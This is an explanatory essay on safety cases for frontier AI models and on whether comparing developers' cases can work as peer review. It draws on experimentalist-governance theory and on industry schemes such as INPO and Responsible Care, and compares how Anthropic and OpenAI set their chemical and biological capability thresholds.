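# Comparing safety cases across frontier AI developers as a form of peer review

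## What is a safety case, and what should comparing them achieve?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, and each company has its own way of deciding. A safety case supports that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context of use. Older industries such as nuclear power and aviation developed the practice, and AI developers have only begun to adopt it.

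Several organisations now compare what developers publish and how their models behave in tests. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety practices. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, sometimes before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work.

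One theory of regulation holds that when nobody yet knows the right method, each firm should try its own, explain the results to people who can judge them, and then help revise the common standard. Under this theory, comparing safety cases should help improve that standard, not just list how companies' tests differ. Whether today's comparisons do this is an open question, and the answer depends on what material there is to compare.

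### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments.

Suppose that a company called Alder (an invented one) wants to sell access to a new model, and worries that the model might help somebody without laboratory training to make a dangerous pathogen. Alder's safety case might run like this:

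- Scope: customers reach the model only through Alder's servers, and the case lapses after six months or after any further training.
- Objective: the model adds no more than a stated, very small amount to the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak.
- Argument: a novice would have to get through five steps, the model gives no useful help with the two hardest, and no tool that users could attach to it within six months would change that.
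- Evidence: test scores on those two steps, a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine, and a forecast of how far new tools could improve the model.

An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it could not do the harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that defines unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least one in ten million that the system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and the developer has to write a new case once the margin is used up. Buhl and colleagues say the sketch only illustrates the form, and they don't claim that such a case would be sound even for a near-term system.

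A safety case differs from ordinary test reporting in its burden of proof. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to persuade the reader otherwise. The claim also has to be about an outcome, and "We ran the best tests available" describes a process. Even good results need an explanation of why, together, they show that the system is safe. Once Alder has written that explanation down, a critic can question specific parts of it, such as whether the novices in the trial had two hours with the model or two weeks, and why Alder chose five steps.

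Buhl and colleagues report that some engineers think safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and nearly as hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

### What developers publish instead

Few full safety cases for frontier models are public. People who compare developers therefore mostly compare other documents, of which three matter.

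A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for managing severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its framework a Preparedness Framework. A safety framework typically contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risk its models pose. It is the closest of the three to a safety case because the developer uses evidence to argue for a conclusion about risk. However, developers write risk reports on a schedule and often cover several models in one report, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting.

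Alder might promise in its framework to add safeguards to any model that scores above 40% on its pathogen test. The system card would give the new model's score, say 31%, and in a risk report Alder might explain why it thinks the danger from all its current models is low. Alder could do all this without explaining why it set the threshold at 40%. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case goes further than following a framework because the developer also has to justify the framework and show why a system below the threshold is safe enough to release in the way proposed.

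A reader comparing two system cards has two sets of results but has to reconstruct the arguments. Publishing more safety cases would not immediately solve this problem. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues described the methods for writing safety cases as early-stage, and researchers still disagree about what a good one contains.

### Rules that state a goal

Goal-based regulation sets the outcome a firm must demonstrate and lets the firm choose the method. Specific rules instead prescribe the method, such as which valve to use or which test to run. Safety regulation in energy, petrochemicals and transport once relied on rules about design. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and the safety case spread as the alternative. Some regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical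 plants and railways must now approve a safety case before they license a firm to build or operate.

The argument for regulating frontier AI by stating goals, rather than specific rules, is mostly that too little is known to write good rules. The systems are new and change quickly, and nobody understands their inner workings well enough to say which precautions are sufficient. Developers also know more about them than regulators do. A rule written now may be wrong from the start, and if it is slow to change, it will hold everyone to a poor practice. Buhl and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of stating goals. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so two reviewers may disagree and a weak case may pass. Outsiders will struggle to check a long technical file that may not be fully public. Regulators who never have to specify good practice may stop learning what it is and come to depend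 on the industry for their opinions. Buhl and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in the abstract.

A goal leaves room for several methods, which matters for comparison. A second invented company, Birch, has a model that *can* help with the two hardest steps, so it cannot use Alder's argument. Birch argues that its filters block dangerous questions, that it checks the identity of customers who ask about biology, and that its staff would notice an attempt to get round both. If the law had prescribed a filter, comparing the two firms would have shown only which of them had installed one. Under a goal, the firms have chosen different methods that they expect to keep the same danger low, and each has learned something that the other would like to know.

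### Sabel and Zeitlin's model

Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist, call the organised use of such differences experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements:

1. Central and local bodies, with outside stakeholders, provisionally set broad goals and the metrics for judging progress towards them.
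2. Local bodies have wide discretion to pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return they report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of others who use different means to the same general ends.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the metrics and the decision-making procedures in response to the review.

The model grew out of the European Union, where "local" mostly meant national ministries and regulators. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, found the pattern in fields from telecommunications to drug authorisation and ship safety. They insist that the elements are functions rather than institutions, so a standing agency may carry out the review in one field and an informal forum in another. We can therefore ask whether a trade association or a government test laboratory performs the same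 function for AI developers.

In their view, the model depends on two background conditions. The first is strategic uncertainty, where policymakers know roughly what they want but not how to get it. The second is that power is spread widely enough that no single actor can impose a solution without considering the rest. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, similarly places the model in cases where the EU's institutions lack clear competence and its member states will not accept a single policy. Frontier AI fits the first condition very well. It fits the second roughly, because a handful of developers and several governments share power, though unequally.

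*A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) uses the example of road deaths to explain why it is useful to compare different means to the same end. Dorf and Sabel argue that a legislature that wants fewer road deaths should let local governments choose between driver education, safety devices in cars or some mixture, rather than order a higher drinking age. In return, local governments must give reasons for their choices and expose those reasons to public scrutiny by comparing results. If every district raised the drinking age, the comparison would show which district had enforced it best, but not whether the drinking age was the right thing to work on. Dorf and Sabel argue that a flaw in a failing programme's basic design tends to stay hidden until somebody compares the programme with one built differently.

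Comparison also makes excuses harder to defend. A government will struggle to convince its citizens that it must give up one aim to achieve another when a similar government next door achieves both. Likewise, Alder could not easily maintain that outside testing would delay its models by months if Birch had allowed such testing and released on time. Dorf and Sabel want comparison to reveal a gap between current and possible practice that is large enough to start an argument at home. It need not yield a recipe that others can copy, and they do not expect one. They call the exercise benchmarking, but AI researchers use that word for scoring models on a set of test tasks, so "practice benchmarking" is the clearer name for comparing how organisations pursue the same goal.

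The theory also changes what accountability means. Normally a superior gives instructions and checks whether the subordinate followed them, but that fails when the superior could not have written useful instructions. In the 2007 paper, Sabel and Zeitlin instead require a decision-maker to justify its choice to others in comparable situations, because they know enough to tell a good reason from a bad one. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, treat this duty to explain as a distinguishing feature of the model. They contrast it with Elinor Ostrom's studies of villages that manage a shared pasture or fishery, where much of what people know can stay unspoken.

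### The worse rule in the background

Sabel and Zeitlin do not think that peer review is enough by itself. Participants may ignore the recommendations, take part without real effort or, worse, slant their reports to look good. Their remedy is what lawyers call a penalty default, a rule that all the parties would hate and that takes effect if they fail to agree.

The idea comes from contract law, where Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner worked it out in 1989. Suppose a seller who delivers late owes the buyer only for losses the seller could have foreseen. A buyer with an unusual amount at stake then has a reason to say so before signing, because the seller otherwise wouldn't owe for the extra loss. The rule pushes the better-informed party to speak, even if most buyers and sellers would have preferred a different rule.

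Sabel and Zeitlin apply this to regulation, using the example of the Florence Electricity Forum, where European energy regulators, ministries, companies and consumer groups have met since 1998 to work out the rules of a common electricity market. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law. The threat worked because everyone at the forum knew that competition law, which works case by case and after the fact, is a crude way to run an electricity grid. De Burca and colleagues find the same arrangement in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Committees of regulators and industrial users examined whether substitutes existed and could exempt essential uses for a time, while countries that stayed outside the treaty faced the threat of trade sanctions.

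For Alder and Birch, a penalty default might be a ban on releasing any model above a certain size unless both firms pass a credible review. The ban would block harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but it would still give each firm good reason to open its files and to complain if the other was bluffing.

### Five conditions for peer review

The five conditions below are for judging whether a particular comparison counts as peer review. Sabel and Zeitlin give no such checklist, so the conditions are this reference's interpretation of their model, reduced to what an outsider can check.

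The first condition, a common goal, comes from the first element. Without one, two firms are answering different questions. The third element gives the next two conditions. Its reporting requires comparable accounts, and its peer review requires a competent reviewer with access to the evidence, since a reviewer who sees only summaries has to take the important parts on trust. The fourth condition, a duty to answer, is the obligation that comes with local discretion, the second element. The last condition, revision of the standard, is the fourth element itself. Discretion is not on the list because frontier developers already have plenty of it. The penalty default is left out because it is only one reason firms might honour the duty to answer, and there could be others.

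| Condition | Alder and Birch meet it if | They fail it if |
|---|---|---|
| A common goal | both argue towards the same ceiling on the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak | Alder promises "no serious assistance" and Birch promises "leading safeguards" |
| Comparable accounts | both set out scope, argument and evidence, with enough detail for the other to rerun the tests | Alder gives a score on a private test and Birch a paragraph about its filters |
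| A competent reviewer with access to the evidence | specialists in biological weapons read the full files and attack Birch's filters themselves | reviewers work from what the firms chose to publish |
| A duty to answer | Birch has to reply when reviewers ask why it trusts filters that they got past in an afternoon | Birch thanks the reviewers and releases the model |
| Revision of the standard | the ceiling, the tests or the minimum safeguards change for both firms | the findings go into a report and the rules stay as they were |

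Dorf and Sabel propose "rolling best-practice rules", which change as firms' own practice changes. In one version, the safest method in use becomes the standard, and other firms get a grace period to adopt it or find an equivalent. In the other, the regulator bases the minimum standard on the worst performers and raises it as they improve. A firm with a better method also has a reason to want it to become the standard, because its rivals then have to pay to catch up.

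De Burca and colleagues split the model into five steps and hold that a system lacking any one of them is something else. The same strictness seems right here. A descriptive comparison, which records differences but obliges nobody to explain or change anything, is not peer review, even if it fully meets the first three conditions. It can still be accurate and useful to a journalist or a customer.

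### Ranking and asking for reasons

Many comparisons are rankings, in which, say, Alder scores 62 and Birch scores 48. Rankings are quick to read, and a low place embarrasses people, but whoever builds the scale must already know what good practice looks like. Experimentalist governance is meant for situations in which nobody knows that. Birch may have scored 48 because the scale awards points when a model fails dangerous-capability tests and none for filters. Its score would then reflect the scale builder's preference for Alder's method.

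Asking developers why their safety cases differ can reveal problems that adding up points would miss. Alder gave the novices in its trial two hours with the model, and Birch gave its novices two weeks. A reviewer would ask why. Alder might have found that novices learn nothing after the first hour, in which case Birch is wasting money. Or Alder might have no answer, in which case its trial needs repeating.

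Numbers are still useful. Sabel and Simon's *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* describes a central government that measures local performance to prompt learning and the revision of standards. It contrasts this with market-style regulation, which relies on price signals and leaves officials as little discretion as possible. Dorf and Sabel show how an unflattering comparison can lead to an explanation. Citizens of a badly run district point to a better one, their government protests that the comparison is unfair, and to prove it the government has to release information it had withheld. Rankings can produce explanations in this way only when someone the organisation cannot ignore presses for them.

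### Objections to the theory

The best-known objection is that all this works only because there is a traditional hierarchy behind it. The political scientist Adrienne Héritier has argued that European regulators and firms cooperate in the "shadow of hierarchy", bargaining because they know that public authorities can take over if they fail. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that in cases like the Florence forum, the authorities could not have taken over because they had no workable rules to impose and could only threaten disorder. Rangoni's thesis on European energy regulation gives this reply some support. It found that the Commission turned to experimentalist policymaking when it was more uncertain, even where the shadow of hierarchy was weaker.

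The reply shows that the authority need not know the answer, but not that peer review can work without an authority able to make things worse for the participants. The Commission plainly had that power in the Florence case. De Burca and colleagues allow for substitutes, such as a large country's trade sanctions, a widely held norm or a consumer boycott. Peer review among AI developers would depend on whether any of these exists and whether the developers fear it.

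A second group of critics thinks that the theory underrates power. Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, argued that properly judging what this form of governance does for democracy requires closer attention to representation. The point applies with some force to a review among AI companies, because developers and their expert reviewers would be assessing a danger that falls mostly on people who chose neither of them.

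Dorf and Sabel address a related worry, that the strong will outlast the weak in any discussion. They grant that wealth helps in bargaining, since the rich can wait, but argue that elites split and one faction may look for allies among the weak, especially when nobody is certain where their interests lie. They point out that English serfs won better terms after the Black Death had made labour scarce, and that poor neighbourhoods in Chicago ran community policing as successfully as wealthy ones. In *Experimentalist governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) likewise argue that experimentalist reforms have their own way of overcoming disparities of power.

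These examples offer less reassurance about AI than they seem to. The serfs could withhold something the landlords needed, whereas an outside reviewer of a frontier model usually needs the developer more than the reverse, because the developer decides who sees the model. De Burca and colleagues concede that participants may temper their criticism "in return for access to decision makers".

Participants may also follow every step of the comparison procedure and learn nothing. *Architecture and policymaking*, an article on European energy regulation, supports this concern. It describes how officials can use the same procedures in an experimentalist or a hierarchical way, depending on how uncertain they are and on who really holds power. A reviewer of *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a volume on the model's spread beyond Europe, accused Zeitlin of cherry-picking favourable details from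 his contributors' often sceptical chapters. The theorists claim less than their critics sometimes imply. In 2007 Sabel and Zeitlin wrote that the evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of how well the new institutions worked, and that they were not attempting one. There are encouraging cases, such as rival forest-certification schemes that moved closer together under public comparison, and nuclear operators have long reviewed one another's plants. But peer review of AI safety cases would combine two ideas that have each been only lightly tested.

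Dorf and Sabel answer that obstruction fails in the long run unless almost none of the participants want to learn, because a few willing ones can find each other, publish a measure and leave the rest to explain themselves. It is safe to assume that hundreds of local governments will include a few willing participants, but half a dozen companies racing one another might include almost none.

The hardest objection to applying experimentalism to AI concerns the harm that mistakes can do, because experimentalism is a theory of learning by doing. Dorf and Sabel say they want it to be hard to stop an experiment merely by imagining the harm it might do, whereas the author of a safety case must presume harm until the argument rebuts that presumption. De Burca and colleagues say the model is unlikely to work well when the potential harm is severe and irreversible, when there is deep conflict over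 who gets what, or when there is no usable penalty default.

Dorf and Sabel have a partial answer, developed for food, medicines and other products whose first real failure could be a disaster. Producers and regulators identify the points in the process where a hazard could enter, watch each one closely, and compare and improve the controls there without waiting for anyone to fall ill. For Alder and Birch, this means comparing failed filters, near misses and tests that turned out to be too easy. This works only if the firms have identified the right points to watch, which they may not have done for a new kind of system.

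## What happened when other industries compared their safety practice?

Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, forest certifiers and offshore oil companies have built schemes for comparing how they handle safety or environmental harm. Three of the four schemes followed a disaster. They share much of their design, but only the nuclear one clearly meets all five conditions for peer review. The best evidence of failure comes from the chemical industry's scheme, which policymakers had recommended to other industries as a model.

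### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that sets standards above the legal minimum and inspects its members against them. The classic account, Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the operators' belief that one company's accident could ruin all the others.

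INPO describes its procedure in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Roughly every two years a team visits each plant and compares what it sees with written criteria for 15 areas of the plant's work. The team includes "peers", who do the same job at another company's plant. INPO expected the industry to lend about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. About a third of INPO's technical staff are also on loan, usually for 18 to 24 months, and they take what they learn back to their own companies. Between visits INPO watches each plant's performance data for early signs of decline.

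INPO gives the plant a written report and an overall numerical grade, both confidential. Rees describes a closed meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's grades. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that such disclosure embarrasses poor performers even when no outsiders are present.

A bad grade also costs money, because INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect what members pay. If a company doesn't fix its problems, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO must also make sure that the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", learns of any breach of federal rules INPO discovers. According to King and Lenox,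 INPO has twice chosen to show the agency its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the agency ordered a shutdown.

INPO meets the five conditions more fully than any of the other schemes. Its members work to the same criteria, the reviewers walk through the plant, and INPO checks that members have corrected what the reviewers found. It also revises the standard. When serious engineering events became more frequent in 2014, INPO issued recommendations to every plant, which became a permanent part of what it expects. Comparable accounts took the longest to achieve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that all the stations in his remit, including foreign ones, began reporting the same data only about three years earlier, when INPO was already more than 40 years old.

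The evidence that all this made reactors safer is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO reported that radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s level, and later that both remained near their lowest ever. These are INPO's own figures, and outsiders can't see the plant reports behind them. In January 2025 INPO wrote that its plan to halve the number of consequential events (the precursors of more serious ones) by 2030 was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders have no good way to check.

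There is also no control group, because every company with a licence to run an American reactor belongs to INPO. The improvement could be due as much to the NRC or to better equipment. Marc Schneiberg and Gerald Berk had a similar problem when they studied American manufacturers' associations of the early twentieth century, whose members compared costs to learn from one another. Schneiberg (2012) admits in *Towards a pragmatist social science?* that the most they could show was that industries with such associations did no worse than industries without them.

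### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made taking part a condition of membership.

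Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

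Unlike INPO, Responsible Care did not include most of its industry, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used the reports of toxic releases that American factories have to file with the federal government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and used the gap between actual and predicted emissions to measure how polluting the plant was compared with similar plants.

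Firms in the programme polluted more than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 members kept improving at their old pace while non-members sped up.

How far to trust this finding depends on the statistical method. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own earlier record, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. They therefore claim with some confidence that the programme didn't help, but are more cautious about saying it did harm. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their own study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised two further doubts. Firms that choose to join may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect pollution. In addition, King and Lenox had estimated plant sizes partly from very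 unreliable production figures. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) address the first doubt by using reasons for joining that are unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the programme, though nothing about the Louisiana plant has changed. Using such differences, they found that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

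The same two researchers found the opposite result when they studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction.

From 2005, the association required outside certifiers to check every member, a step critics had said was missing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on accidents.

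| Study | Sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | members cut pollution more slowly, or no faster, depending on the method |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants by one method, 0.66 by another |
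| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | certification had no discernible effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents |

None of these studies settles why the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution, but a reasonable guess is that accidents make the news and routine emissions mostly don't. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after a major crisis in the chemical industry, an accident at one firm did more harm to other firms than it had before the crisis. Members therefore had a selfish reason to care about one another's accidents, but hardly any to care about one another's routine emissions.

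Barnett and King also found that this spillover harm shrank once the industry had set up its new body. If they are right, Responsible Care relieved some of the pressure that had led companies to create it, while its members' pollution record did not improve. King and Lenox also worried that a shared code could act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless firms look alike from outside.

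Before 2005, Responsible Care met none of the five conditions properly. Its members shared an aim but set no level of performance to reach, they assessed their own work, and nobody could hold them accountable for it. Certification added an outside reviewer but had no visible effect on pollution or accidents. Perhaps the certifiers had too little to assess, since checking that a company follows a code reveals its procedures, and the original codes had never specified results to achieve.

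### Rival forest labels

In forest certification, unlike the other cases, people compared the organisations that wrote the standards. In the early 1990s, after attempts to negotiate an international forest convention failed, private groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to define good forestry and certify forests managed that way. Businesses backed rival schemes, which operate under an umbrella body, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). Shops that wanted to sell responsibly produced timber had to decide which labels to trust.

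The retailers, together with government purchasing agencies and industry associations, therefore compared the schemes in public. Sabel and Zeitlin report that this led the industry schemes to raise their standards and the FSC to make certification cheaper and more practical, though the two sides still differed somewhat on key issues.

The wood certification case does well on revising the standard, a condition that most comparisons fail. The schemes had roughly the same goal, and the standards and governance rules being compared were open to inspection. Schemes had to answer criticism because they risked losing customers if they couldn't defend their rules. Governments funded the schemes and preferred certified wood in their own purchasing, but no agency was ready to shut anyone down.

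Sabel and Zeitlin's evidence is about rules, though, and doesn't show what happened to the forests. Two standards can also converge because the stricter one was weakened. When the FSC made certification cheaper, it may have dropped pointless paperwork or protections, and we can't tell which from the convergence alone.

### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing a major oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, wanted the industry to police itself as well as accept tougher regulation, and used INPO as its example. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that INPO was then inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, and that the commission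 asked whether oil and gas companies could do something similar. The commission's argument opens with a chapter titled *Safety is not proprietary*, and AI developers could usefully be asked whether they agree with that statement.

The commission thought it mattered who ran the scheme. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's technical standards but also lobbied for the industry, and Petroleum News reported the commission's view that the lobbying compromised the standards. INPO doesn't campaign publicly for nuclear power, in order to keep its credibility. In 2011 the oil industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety as part of the American Petroleum Institute.

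The Center has outside auditors check its members' safety-management systems, and it publishes pooled incident data. Of the five conditions, this provides a common standard and a reviewer with some access. But outsiders can't use pooled data to identify a company that does worse than the others, or to make it explain why. The arrangement looks closer to Responsible Care with certification than to INPO, which is not encouraging. However, the hazard is a visible one, and Responsible Care seems to have done some good with hazards of that kind.

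Offshore oil also had long experience of safety cases, because Britain already required them for its North Sea platforms. The Deepwater Horizon commission was fairly favourable to the British system. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* called this "very disturbing" because, in its view, safety cases leave oil companies to do work that regulators should do. Still, the commission found a worse safety record in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. The companies' own attitudes can't easily explain this difference alone, which suggests that their regulators also made a difference.

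### Would the same conditions hold among AI developers?

INPO's members have an interest in one another's safety because, as Place told Gallier, a significant event at any nuclear plant causes trouble for the entire industry. AI developers share this interest to a degree. If somebody used a model from Alder, one of the two invented developers, to start an outbreak, new laws would probably bind its rival Birch as well. But most utilities gain nothing when a distant reactor shuts down, whereas Birch could be selling to Alder's customers within a day. A developer that advertises itself as the careful one also hopes the public will distinguish it from the rest.

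The chemical results suggest that companies have a shared fate for only some harms. If developers behave as the chemical firms did, comparing safety cases should work best on failures that would embarrass all of them, such as a widely reported attack carried out with a model's help. It should help less with a dangerous-capability test that was too easy, because that flaw might never become public.

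Access for peer reviewers would be harder to arrange among AI developers than in nuclear power. INPO has 22 members and can borrow an inspector from a company that doesn't compete with the plant. Half a dozen AI developers sell to the same customers worldwide, so nearly every competent peer works for a rival. INPO's members also promise not to use what they learn for competitive advantage, and they keep power-market data out of the exchange. According to King and Lenox, Rees thought it mattered that regulation had reduced economic competition between utilities.

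A utility can show a rival how it maintains its pumps without revealing much about what it sells, but a model's safety case may reveal a good deal about the product. To show that its model can't help with the hardest steps in making a pathogen, Alder would have to reveal what the model *can* do, perhaps before release, and possibly how Alder trained it. Birch's filters would be easier to discuss because few customers choose a model for its filters, although a detailed description could help people get round them. Rivals might therefore be able to compare their safeguards some time before they could compare their evidence about capabilities.

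The nuclear industry now faces this problem too, because companies designing new kinds of reactor compete on the design, much as AI developers compete on the model. Place told Gallier that these companies understandably want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them so that they could talk. INPO had had little contact with others, many of which make very small reactors. If INPO has trouble getting such companies to share, even with four decades of trust and a federal regulator behind it, a new body for AI developers should expect at least as much trouble.

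INPO can raise a poorly performing member's insurance bill, take its concerns to the board over the chief executive, and, as a last resort, suspend the member. King and Lenox point out that American competition law often restricts how far rivals may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, and that would apply to AI companies too. Expulsion from an association of developers would also do little harm unless outsiders cared about membership, as retailers did in forestry. Large corporate customers, insurers or government purchasers could fill that role for AI if they understood the comparison well enough to act on it.

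King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Later studies of certification suggest that being informed and being an outsider are both necessary but not quite enough. The certifiers were outsiders and presumably learned something about the plants, but they could not close one down, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, so an American AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have no equivalent regulator to send a damning file to.

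INPO's success also depends on secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with Dorf and Sabel's hope that citizens will use comparisons to challenge their own government. INPO holds that plant staff speak frankly only because the results stay private. The public can accept this secrecy partly because the NRC does its own inspections and can see some of INPO's data. If AI developers kept their reviews equally private and no agency like the NRC inspected them, the public would have to trust the developers.

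The AI industry's small number of firms does favour cooperation. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the common reputation to contribute more than their share, and King and Lenox cite Du Pont as a chemical company with good reason to do so. But firms also joined Responsible Care for protection. The programme attracted large, well-known companies with reputations to lose as well as companies that polluted more than comparable firms, and a member's signature on the code didn't show which kind it was.

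## Can different developers' safety arguments be compared?

The nuclear industry's reviewers needed about four decades to get the same data from every plant, so AI developers' accounts are probably not comparable yet. The differences are easiest to see in a single claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both say, in some form, that their leading models give acceptably little help towards chemical or biological weapons.

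This comparison uses one recent model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It has since released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but still recommends Opus 5.5 for most work, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

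The two companies reached conclusions that sound alike. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2" ones. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's next level up is "Critical". So each company thinks its model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards and safe enough to sell with them.

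### Do "High" and "CB-1" name the same danger?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, defines three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the help against what the novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Tier 3 if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological agent with no human involved. Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to the labels High and Critical.

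Anthropic's CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make, obtain and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons and covers, roughly, models that could replace scarce experts or greatly speed up their work.

High and CB-1 are therefore close. Both concern somebody with modest training and a weapon that already exists, so treating them as equivalent wouldn't be badly misleading. A reviewer would still want to know what baseline Anthropic uses. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so a model can be rated High even if it adds nothing to what last year's models could do. A developer whose baseline was today's internet, including rival chatbots, might find that each new model added only a little. No model would then cross the threshold, even if the small additions amounted to a large increase over time.

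The upper levels match less well, so two developers could agree on every fact about a model and still rate it differently. Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers, had a model that could run a laboratory's robots and produce a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish. OpenAI's definition would put that model in Tier 3. Anthropic describes CB-2 as relating to novel weapons, so the model might not be in CB-2.

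The same label can also rest on different amounts of evidence. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that one 2025 model could meaningfully help a novice, but that it would take a precautionary approach. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published pages, has kept the wording. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it was "treating" the models as High. For GPT-6.2, it said the models "meet" the threshold. Erring towards the higher level is sensible, but it means OpenAI sometimes applies High because it found that a model meets the threshold and sometimes because it couldn't rule that out, a difference that a table of labels wouldn't show.

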